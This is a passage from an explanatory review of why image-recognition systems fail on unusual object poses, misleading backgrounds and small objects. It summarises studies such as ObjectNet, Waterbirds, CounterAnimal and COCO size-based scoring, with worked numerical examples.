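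They then chose each object's rotation, position and distance from the camera at random. For the median object, the network was right 3.09% of the time. It gave confident wrong answers from 797 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a median of 240 different wrong labels per object. Turning an object only 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the network had recognised could cause an error. In a separate test, the network did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. This is good evidence that rotation caused many of the errors.

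The 3% figure, however, reflects distance as well as pose. Most of the correct answers came from objects near the camera, so some of the failures were due to scale. The random poses also gave an upside-down bus the same weight as an upright one, so the figure covers the range of possible poses, which is very different from the range seen on a street.

Alcorn and colleagues repeated the test in bright, medium and dark settings. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between settings, which is small compared with the fall from 83% but large compared with a score of 3.09%. Better lighting did not prevent the failures, but because the network failed almost every time, the test can't show how much lighting matters for views it would otherwise recognise.

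Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, ResNet-50 also got 99.4% wrong, and YOLOv3, a detector trained on COCO, got 75.5% wrong. Such overlap is largely inevitable when networks fail on nearly all poses. Adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training set did not help much with other objects of the same classes, so a network trained on one overturned bus could still fail to recognise another.

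People can often name objects in unusual poses if they have enough time. In 2024, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* found that people with unlimited viewing time did better than every system tested except Google's Gemini 1.5. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to about that of the other systems. The pictures therefore held enough information to identify the objects, and most of the systems' errors came from failing to use it.

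### Household objects on their sides

Tests on rendered images don't show what happens with real photographs. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app gave the workers random instructions on how to turn each object, where to hold the camera and which room to use, so a chair might be photographed on its back in a bathroom. This broke the usual links between an object, its pose and its surroundings. The set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, of which 113 match ImageNet classes, and its licence forbids training on it.

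Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Borji objected that the test confused two tasks, because ImageNet pictures usually show one large object, whereas many ObjectNet pictures show several. A network that names the table instead of the teapot on it may still be able to recognise the teapot. He drew boxes round the labelled objects in 18,574 pictures and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes.

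Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points when Borji ran both versions himself, and by 10 to 15 points compared with the scores Barbu and colleagues had published. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Barbu and colleagues had described the objects as largely centred and unoccluded. That is consistent with Borji's complaint, since a centred, fully visible object can still have many other things around it.

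Cropping did not close the gap with ImageNet, and Borji concluded that the networks still did badly. The remaining gap reflects the effect of unusual poses better than the original 40 to 45 points, but it still includes other effects. Borji found many of the pictures hard even for people, and the homes contained types of chair and teapot that may be rare in ImageNet.

Later networks narrowed the gap considerably. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that a large convolutional network reached a top-1 accuracy of 54.6% on the whole pictures and 60.4% on Borji's crops. Cropping added only about 6 points, perhaps partly because the whole-picture test already cut away some of the margins. Yu, Wang and colleagues reported in *CoCa* (2022) that their vision-language model scored 82.7% on ObjectNet and 86.3% on ImageNet without further training for either test. The ImageNet test has far more classes,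 so the small difference does not mean that unusual views lower accuracy by only 4 points. Still, odd views of household objects are a much smaller obstacle than in 2019.

### The dispute over shape and texture

When an object bends or turns, its outline changes, but its surface pattern, or texture, mostly stays the same. A network that relied on texture might recognise a curled cat by its fur but fail on a plain white mug seen from above. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether networks do rely on texture.

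*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concluded that networks use short edges and how they join, but do not seem to represent how the parts form a whole. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, by some of the same researchers, summarizes the evidence. When the networks were shown a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, they classified it by its surface. They did badly on silhouettes of animals and could not classify outline drawings at all.

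Geirhos and colleagues made the contrast famous in the same year, with pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's and about 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. The network's reliance on surface patterns became known as texture bias.

Such conflict pictures measure only which cue a network favours, so a network can raise its shape score by getting worse at texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead weakened shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured how much worse networks and people performed. Convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, and modern training methods or newer designs reduced this dependence. That result contradicts the claim of texture bias but fits the 2018 finding that networks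 neglect the overall arrangement.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) measures sensitivity to arrangement directly. It uses an image generator to make pairs of pictures, with each pair built from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Because the pieces are the same, a network can tell the two pictures apart only by the arrangement. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a network names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would score about 1.2%.

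The best of 86 networks came close to the human score, while some others showed almost no sensitivity to arrangement. A ViT-B/16 transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which has the same basic design but was trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal, at 76.4% and 75.0%. Training on pictures with altered textures, a standard way to reduce texture bias, hardly changed the score.

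Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention inside DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1%. The score dropped sharply when each patch in the middle layers could attend only to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when each could attend only to more distant ones. The network was therefore combining information from widely separated parts of the picture. The anagrams are artificial paintings of a few kinds of object, so the results show that some networks can use overall arrangement, but not how often they do so in photographs.

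Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias comes from the design of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information through their layers only once, and that more data will not remove it. The anagram results are partly consistent with this, since transformers scored highest. But the 54-point gap between the two ViT-B/16 networks must come mainly from their training, so changing the architecture is not enough by itself.

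### Silhouettes and ordinary photographs

A study by Kato, He and colleagues at New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, compared how well people and networks use global shape. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, the researchers tested more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 manipulated pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its overall outline.

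Every network did worse than people on the silhouettes, and none reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. The near-human scores on the anagrams are consistent with this, because an anagram still contains eyes, legs and shading for a network to combine, while a silhouette has only its edge. Silhouettes are also rare in most training sets, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

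The result does not carry over directly to ordinary photographs, which also show colour, texture, inner edges and surroundings. A network can be poor at silhouettes and still name nearly everything in a photo album. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, suggests that the same weakness could make a system miss a partly hidden pedestrian or a car in fog. That is possible where little except the outline is visible, but the silhouette test contained no such scenes, and Swin-B scored less than three points below people on photographs of objects that really were more than half hidden. Voss also describes the gap as structural and says neither data nor scale is to blame. A comparison of finished networks can't establish that, because it does not show what effect different training would have had.

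Shading also reveals the shape of a solid object, but silhouettes remove it. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes a test with 120,000 pictures of 3D models seen from many viewpoints, each with the texture of a different object. Without shading, five leading networks named the object by its shape in 35% of trials and by its texture in 27%. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials but, unlike the networks, had been told to judge shape. Shading helped people mainly with unusual views, where the outline is least informative, and helped networks mainly with familiar ones. The networks apparently had not learned to use shading where it would have helped most.

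### Viewpoint in newer models

Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, still depend on viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well they could mark the pixels belonging to objects in one view, given reference images from other angles. Accuracy generally fell as the difference in angle grew. CLIP, trained on images paired with text, and the DINO family, trained on unlabelled images, did best overall.

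Working out which way an object faces is harder still. The best existing model tested in *Every9D-22M* (2026) estimated the orientation of everyday objects to within 30 degrees only 23.8% of the time. The figure rises to 47.4% if the scoring allows for symmetrical objects, such as a plain bowl, which has no front. Training on a new collection of real objects added about 14 points to both scores, so much of the failure came from how the models had been trained. *Every9D-22M* notes that earlier datasets strongly favour certain viewpoints.

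Vision-language models detect that an object has turned much more reliably than they estimate how far. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), which tests models on objects rotated about a vertical axis, GPT-5.4 detected a rotation 97.9% of the time but averaged 54.4% over eight tasks, which included estimating the angle and matching rotations between objects. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model from 2024, detected 90.7% of rotations and averaged 35.8%. Neither orientation test measures whether a model can name the object. A model can recognise a chair from every side without being able to estimate its angle, but the angle matters as much as the name for a robot that has to grasp the chair.

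Showing a network the same thing from several positions during training may help. In a talk in May 2026, bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa reported the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on 3D perception (*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, 2026). The networks learned from sequences of views and information about the camera's movement, which links each change in the image to a change in position. Ordinary collections of labelled photographs lack this link because their pictures of chairs, for example, mostly show different chairs.

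## When does the background mislead the system?

An object's surroundings can cause errors in two ways, through clutter and through reliance on context. Clutter makes the picture itself difficult, because the surroundings resemble the object, as bark resembles a moth, or contain other objects that the system may report instead. Reliance on context comes from the training set, from which the system has learned to treat the surroundings as a sign of the object's class. It may then miss a cow on an empty beach, even though the scene has no clutter.

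### Camouflage and competing objects

Networks find outlines partly by comparing neighbouring pixels. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 112 121 114 on bark, 118 113 120 on a moth and 115 122 on the bark beyond it. The steps from each pixel to the next are 9, −7, 4, −5, 7, −5 and 7. The steps at the moth's edges, 4 and −5, are smaller than every step within the bark, so no threshold on these differences can pick out the moth. A larger pattern, such as the symmetry of its wings, may still reveal the moth, but a network has to learn to use it.

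Movement can also reveal a camouflaged animal. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) lists camouflage among six difficulties of pictures from camera traps, which are unattended cameras triggered by heat or motion. When biologists cannot identify an animal in one frame, they follow its movement through the other frames in the burst.

Most research on camouflage concerns finding the hidden animal, and little of it addresses matching such scenes with text, according to *Camouflage-aware Image-Text Retrieval via Expert Collaboration* (2026). A system trained only on pictures with a hidden animal can also learn that every picture contains one. *CFCamo* (2026) describes a small vision-language model trained either to locate the animal or to abstain. Its scores on four general tests stayed within 1% of the original model's, so the training did little harm to its other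 abilities.

Adding an object to a photograph can make a detector miss or mislabel both that object and others in the scene. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into other photographs at many positions. A leading detector missed an elephant in a living room at several positions and called it a chair at another. With the elephant in the room, the detector also failed to report a cup and a book it had previously found, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

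Ordinary occlusion caused much of this effect. In 29 pictures, the pasted object substantially changed the detections of the original objects at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% of positions where it covered none of them. The pasted objects also had unnaturally sharp edges, which may have interfered with detection.

Rosenfeld and colleagues traced one error to features from neighbouring pixels. The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label was still wrong when they blanked everything outside the cat's bounding box, but it changed to "cat" when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog". A rectangular box around a cat also contains some background, which affects the features the detector uses to label the box. Some of what lies outside the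 box affects them too, because deep units respond to large areas of the image.

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a similar test in which an image generator added new objects to photographs of roads. Grounding DINO missed some of them, and its misses depended more on where an object was than on what it was. For example, it detected a generated robot on some parts of a road but not on others. An unlikely combination of object and scene does not seem to be the main problem, at least for this detector.

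### How a network learns that grass means cow

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 pictures of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. The rule "grass means cow and sand means camel" labels 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures correctly without using any pixels from the animals. Training lowers the average loss, and this rule removes most of it. The rule will also score 95% on a test set with the same mix.

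Splitting the test set into four groups, one for each pairing of animal and background, exposes the problem. The rule scores 100% on cows on grass and camels on sand, and 0% on the other two groups. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%. Real networks usually combine evidence from the animal and the background. If 95% of the test images show the usual pairings, a network that is right on 99% of those and 60% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 60, or about 97%, which looks excellent.

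Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found a gap of almost exactly this size. They made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting bird photographs onto scenes of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

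The network had labelled all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 exceptions. It had apparently memorised these few pictures without learning to recognise other waterbirds on land. (In such a small group, a handful of wrong labels would also do disproportionate harm.)

Sagawa and colleagues tried group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the average loss on the worst group instead of on all pictures. They added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy was 96.6%. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, probably because a network that could no longer memorise the exceptions relied even more on the background. Group DRO requires a record of each training picture's group, so someone has to suspect the correlation beforehand.

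The correlation in Waterbirds is artificial, but training on pictures from the web can have a similar effect. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested whether CLIP could tell crabs from spiders and found that it was right on only about 42% of spiders on a beach. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the beach was misleading it.

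### Familiar animals at unfamiliar places

Beery and colleagues used real photographs to test whether vision systems rely on an object's surroundings. In one of their examples, a commercial image tagger was 99% confident that a picture taken in a pasture showed a cow. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

The main experiment used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The researchers trained an Inception-v3 classifier on pictures from ten places, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same places and on pictures from nine new places. The table gives the top-1 error in per cent.

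| | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1 | 19.6 |

Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved the error, but the error was still more than twice as high at new places as at the training places. Background is therefore only part of the explanation. A crop keeps some of the surroundings, and a new place also brings different lighting, a new camera angle and sometimes another type of camera. Using four times as many pictures from the ten training places raised accuracy at new places by only about 3 percentage points.

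Detecting animals transferred to new places much better than identifying them. A detector's AP fell only from about 77% to 71%, and this gap almost vanished when its most confident frame from each burst was used. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) therefore proposed using a general animal detector everywhere and training only the classifier on a small set of local pictures. *WildIng* (2026) combines the original dataset with pictures from the African savanna to test how well models transfer between regions.

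### Swapping the background

A new camera location changes more than the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the background's effect by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, and pasting them onto other backgrounds. In one version, each new background came from a picture of the same class, and in another, from a picture of a random class. Both versions have cut edges, so the difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of a mismatched background.

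A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% when objects appeared on backgrounds from images of their own class and 76.3% when the backgrounds were random. This gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why ImageNet training helped. When they replaced the object with more background, the networks trained on nine classes were right 42 to 46% of the time, and those trained on ImageNet were right 12 to 21% of the time. Guessing would score 11%.

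They also estimated that classifiers needed the background for about 35% of pictures. They counted every picture that a network got right in its original form but wrong with a random background. Some of those errors must have come from the edges left by cutting out the object, or from a new background that pointed to the wrong class, so the object alone was probably insufficient in fewer than 35% of pictures.

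Newer networks still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the original objects from backgrounds and pasted in other ImageNet objects. They tested 35 models, including transformers and vision-language models, and measured how closely each pasted object was related to the one it replaced. Two classes counted as close if ten trained classifiers used similar weights to recognise them. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairings than for the closest.

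This steady decline did not appear when they measured distance by WordNet or by CLIP's representation of the class names. The effect seems to depend more on how alike two classes look to a classifier than on how related their meanings are. As the distance grew, accuracy mostly fell with natural scenes, but it rose with some backgrounds, more often indoor or other human settings.

Bersch and colleagues also examined why one transformer, ViT-B/16, made errors. In some cases, many of its patches pointed to the right class but the final answer was wrong, so the network had failed to use information it had already extracted. The right class was among its top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes preferred the second answer, if the patches supporting it formed a compact cluster, raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers chose the rule's settings on the same pictures,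 so the gain on new ones may be smaller. However, most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds were of another kind, in which few patches had identified the object.

### Polar bears on grass

Pasted objects look artificial, and tests built from ImageNet may not show what a model has learned from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore collected ordinary wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background. For each animal, their test set, CounterAnimal, pairs a background on which one CLIP model did well with another on which it did badly. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The table gives the average top-1 accuracy of several models in per cent.

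| Model and training data | Easy background | Hard background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to choose the pictures) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, filtered web data | 88.6 | 79.1 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models and better-filtered data reduced the drop, but adding data alone did not. They also concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models. However, the comparison favours ImageNet models because the test pictures were selected using a CLIP model's errors, and that choice heavily affects the ranking. *From What to How* (2025) used other distractors, including 50 known dataset artefacts, and found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers.

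Another weakness of CounterAnimal is that the animal's pose often changes along with the background. Vultures appear against the sky in the easy pictures and in trees in the hard ones, so they are probably flying in the first group and perched in the second. Flamingos are on water in the easy pictures and in the sky in the hard ones. A drop in accuracy may therefore reflect pose as much as background.

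In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to separate these causes by finding which part of each picture most influenced CLIP's answer. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Background regions accounted for 6.2% of the errors on the easy pictures and 7.3% of those on the hard ones, so background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of the easy pictures and 3.4% of the hard ones. By this count, they explain only about 1.4 points of the gap. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

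This count may be too low, because a method that assigns each error to one region can miss errors to which both the animal and the background contributed. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports the general point. It found that isolating the object left the CounterAnimal gap almost unchanged for some CLIP models, at about 10 points for one and 6 for another.

Agarwal and colleagues also used an image generator to put objects of 33 classes into 20 kinds of scene. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no drop for some classes and a drop of more than 50 points for others. Background can therefore matter a great deal, although the generator may also have altered the objects. The classes that suffer seem to depend more on shared training data than on network design. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that misleading cues did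 the most harm to largely the same classes in each, with an average correlation of 0.69 between models.

### Models that answer questions, and robots

Vision-language models make similar mistakes when they answer questions about pictures. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues examined GPT-4o's errors on ordinary picture questions and kept 124 that a misleading cue seemed to have caused. For example, a model may answer "skiing" when the picture shows a person walking with ski poles. The errors include cases of competing objects and cases of reliance on context.

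Researchers tested 15 models from 2025 and earlier on pictures picked for being misleading, so the scores do not measure how often such errors occur in use. The best model scored 35.0%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 31.9%, compared with 85.1% on randomly chosen questions from the same sources. On newly generated pictures with the same misleading cues, o3 scored 50.3%. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, so it could use the right evidence in some of the cases it had failed.

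Models that take both text and images also often confuse an object's colour with that of its background, according to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026).

A background can cause failures even if it predicts nothing. In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control simulated robot arms, always with the same table and walls. It completed 74.9% of tasks in that setting, but only 7.6% when the textures of the table and walls changed. The model could not learn from the training images that these textures were irrelevant. Covering parts of those images with occluders from Coggan and Tong's collection raised success with new textures to 58.1%. On a real robot, the same method raised success under four kinds of visual change from 15.3% to 68.0%.

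### When the surroundings are good evidence

A system that ignored the background would make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The models that Bersch and colleagues tested lost 12 to 16 points of accuracy without the natural background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, it gained 17.3 points on such pictures but became less accurate on normal ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on misleading pictures, which raised its score on unfamiliar misleading cues from 35.2% to 78.4% but lowered its performance on ordinary questions by about 14%.

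People also use surroundings to recognise objects. They can recognise objects out of context, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that it takes them longer. Context is most useful when the object is blurred, tiny or mostly hidden. For example, a dark, blurred shape in a field may look as much like a boat as a cow, but if cows outnumber boats in fields by 1,000 to 1, "cow" is the better answer.

A clear view of an object should outweigh even a strong expectation based on the background. Suppose a sharp picture of an animal on a beach shows details that are 1,000 times as likely for a cow as for a seal, and that seals outnumber cows on beaches by 50 to 1. The odds are then 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1, in favour of a cow. If seals outnumbered cows by 5,000 to 1 in the training pictures taken on beaches, a system might put the odds at 5 to 1 in favour of a seal. It would be using the background sensibly,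 but with odds that are wrong for the place where it is used. A system with the right odds can also make this error if it gives too little weight to what the animal looks like.

An object's usual surroundings can also lead a system to report the object when it is absent. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small vision-language model, on pictures that contained an object's usual surroundings or associated cues but not the object. The model reported the missing object in 56 to 65% of them. Further training to weaken these associations cut the rate to between 12 and 23%.

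## Why does the size of an object in the image matter?

An object's scale, its size in pixels in the image, shrinks as the object moves away from the camera. In the standard pinhole camera model, an object's height in pixels equals the focal length in pixels times the object's real height, divided by its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 1,200 × 1.7 / 20 = 102 pixels tall at 20 metres and about 20 pixels tall at 100 metres. The person's width also shrinks to a fifth, so the person covers only a twenty-fifth as many pixels.

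A network then summarises those pixels on a coarser grid, the feature map. If the map has one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, the nearer person spans about six cells from head to foot and the farther one just over one. A person half a metre wide is 6 pixels wide at 100 metres, so background fills most of that cell.

A better camera can supply the missing detail. Doubling the focal length, measured in pixels, makes the distant person 41 pixels tall. A longer lens does this but narrows the view, while a sensor with finer pixels keeps the view but produces four times as many pixels to process.

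### Why small boxes lose more marks

Detectors score worse on small objects partly because the same error in pixels costs a small box more. Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size but places it 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low. For an object of 10 by 10 pixels, the boxes share 64 pixels and together cover 136, so their IoU is 0.47 and the detection fails the usual threshold of 0.5. For an object of 100 by 100 pixels, the IoU is 9,604/10,396, or 0.92. COCO's main AP score averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so the large box counts as right at nine of them and the small box at none. (An annotator's slip of 2 pixels has the same effect, and annotators miss some small objects altogether.)

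The choice of measure can nearly double a detector's score on small objects. In *Small Object Detection in Complex Backgrounds with Multi-Scale Attention* (2026), one detector had an AP of 21.4 on RGBT-Tiny, a collection of tiny objects in paired colour and thermal images, but 40.1 under a measure that adapts to the object's size. At the stricter threshold of 0.75, the same change of measure raised its score from 18.1 to 47.7, which suggests that it had found many of the objects but placed their boxes slightly wrong.

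Such errors make little difference to a system that counts birds, but they matter when a car estimates distance from the height of a pedestrian's box. If the box is 2 pixels too tall, a person who is 100 metres away is placed at about 91 metres.

### How detectors score by size

COCO reports AP separately for small, medium and large objects. According to *PMMA* (2026), an object is small if its area is at most 32 × 32 pixels and large if it is at least 96 × 96. With the camera described above, a person half a metre wide would count as large within about 11 metres and as small beyond about 35 metres.

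*GTR* (2026) compares several dozen fast detectors on COCO. The table gives AP for a few of them.

| Detector | All | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-FINE-X | 59.3 | 42.3 | 64.2 | 76.4 |
| GTR-L | 58.9 | 42.4 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| GTR-L without Objects365 | 55.5 | 36.8 | 61.1 | 74.8 |
| YOLO26-X | 56.9 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 72.7 |
| YOLO26-S | 47.8 | 29.1 | 52.5 | 64.3 |

All of these detectors score more than 30 points lower on small objects than on large ones. Missing pixels do not explain the whole gap. As the two GTR-L rows show, training first on Objects365, another large collection of photographs with boxes, raised AP by 5.6 points for small objects, 2.9 for medium ones and 1.2 for large ones. The test images were the same, so the pixels of many small objects must have held information that the network had not learned to use. GoogLeNet also struggled with very small or thin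 objects in ImageNet that a practised person could name, which points to the same conclusion.

Detectors score far lower on small objects photographed from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) found that no detector it tested exceeded an AP of 10% on them, while every detector used without further training scored at least 58% on people who appeared large. Further training on drone images raised scores on the small objects only slightly. Size is not the only cause, because aerial pictures also show people and cars from an unusual angle.

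### What shrinking does to fine detail

Many systems shrink a picture before the network processes it. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 to 640 pixels wide reduces a person 20 pixels tall to about 3 pixels. The network then discards more values between its layers, which can distort the remaining detail.

A row of thin stripes might have the pixel values 0 9 0 9 0 9 0 9. Keeping every second value, starting with the first, gives 0 0 0 0, a plain dark surface. If the stripes move by one pixel, the result is 9 9 9 9, a plain bright one. This is aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the grid turns into a false coarse one. Under the sampling theorem, avoiding it requires at least two samples for each repeat of the finest pattern. Averaging neighbouring pixels before discarding any would give 4.5 everywhere, regardless of the stripes' position, but the stripes would be lost.

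Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how much aliasing affects whole networks. They shifted or resized 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel each. People could not see the difference, yet in some tests the network's top answer changed almost 30% of the time. For three of the networks, the rate rose from 6 to 7% when the picture filled the frame as usual to between 18 and 20% when they shrank it and set it in a black border. The border was also unfamiliar to the networks, so the smaller size may explain only part of the increase.

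In one of their networks, the layers together keep one position in 60 in each direction. Its output is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only when the image shifts by multiples of 60 pixels, which is one in 3,600 of the possible shifts. Blurring the feature maps before discarding values helped only partly. These networks are old, but *Lost in Translation* (2024) concludes that newer ones still struggle with small, realistic image changes.

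### Sizes that differ between training and testing

Convolution lets a network recognise a pattern in a new place but not at a new size. A filter that fits a head 15 pixels tall does not fit one 3 pixels tall, so the network has to learn each size from examples. The usual way of preparing ImageNet pictures gives the network the wrong mix of sizes.

During training, a program cuts out a random part of each picture, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, and resizes it to, for example, 224 by 224 pixels. During testing, it resizes the whole picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, as *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) describes. Suppose a picture 500 pixels wide shows a dog 100 pixels wide. In a training crop 250 pixels wide, the dog would be about 90 pixels wide after resizing, but in the test it would be about 51.

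Touvron and colleagues identified this mismatch between object sizes in training and testing in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019). In their worked example, test objects had to be 1.25 times as large to match the training objects. They enlarged the test picture and the central crop together, because enlarging only the picture would have cut off more of the object. A larger input also shifts the typical values inside the network, so the network needs a further adjustment. In a follow-up, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied the correction to a small network and reached 79.3% on ImageNet, half a point more than a version trained with 300 million extra unlabelled images. The two versions may have differed in other parts of their training too, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

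Detectors have to handle a wider range of object sizes than classifiers do. Singh and Davis introduced SNIP to address this in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (2017). SNIP trains the network on each picture at several resolutions, but at each resolution the network learns only from objects within a set range of sizes. For example, it might learn from a person 20 pixels tall only when the picture is enlarged threefold, and from a person 300 pixels tall only when the picture is halved. The network then trains on people between 60 and 150 pixels tall instead of between 20 and 300.

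*Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection* (2021) reports that SNIP improved one detector's results by 3.3% over training and testing at a single resolution, and by 1.9% over testing at several resolutions. The second figure is better evidence for restricting the sizes, because both methods used several resolutions. The drawback is that the detector has to process every picture several times.

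### Pyramids, resolution and tiles

A feature pyramid lets a detector search for objects of several sizes in one pass. The network's early layers preserve precise positions but respond to simple patterns such as edges. Deep layers respond to whole objects, but often on a coarse grid. The pyramid resizes the feature maps from different depths and merges them, so its finer levels also carry information about whole objects.

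GTR's pyramid has three levels, with one position for every 8, 16 and 32 pixels along each side of the image. The person 20 pixels tall spans 2.5 positions on the finest level and 0.6 on the coarsest. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, the levels have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 positions. Adding a level with a position for every 4 pixels would require much more computation, because it would have 25,600 positions, about three times as many as the other levels combined. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) instead improved how the levels are merged, which raised AP by 0.5 to 0.8 points in three detectors. Detection improved most for small objects and may have become slightly worse for large ones.

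Higher input resolution also helps if the camera recorded the detail. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of pixels and, in a transformer that compares every pair of patches, multiplies the number of pairs by 16.

Tiling avoids that growth by cutting the picture into pieces and processing each one separately, so the amount of computation rises only in proportion to the number of tiles. It can still be considerable, since covering a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph with 640 by 640 pixel tiles takes 35 tiles, even with no overlap.

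Tile borders can also cut through objects. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) found in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* that dividing images into quarters without overlap cut through 9 to 19% of the targets. Neighbouring tiles therefore need to overlap by at least the size of one object, so that every object appears whole in some tile.

### Small details in large photographs

Vision-language models divide an image into tokens, each usually covering a small square of pixels. The service that runs the model limits the number of tokens to save time and money. Google's *Vision understanding*, a guide to its open models, notes that lower resolutions are faster to process but capture less detail.

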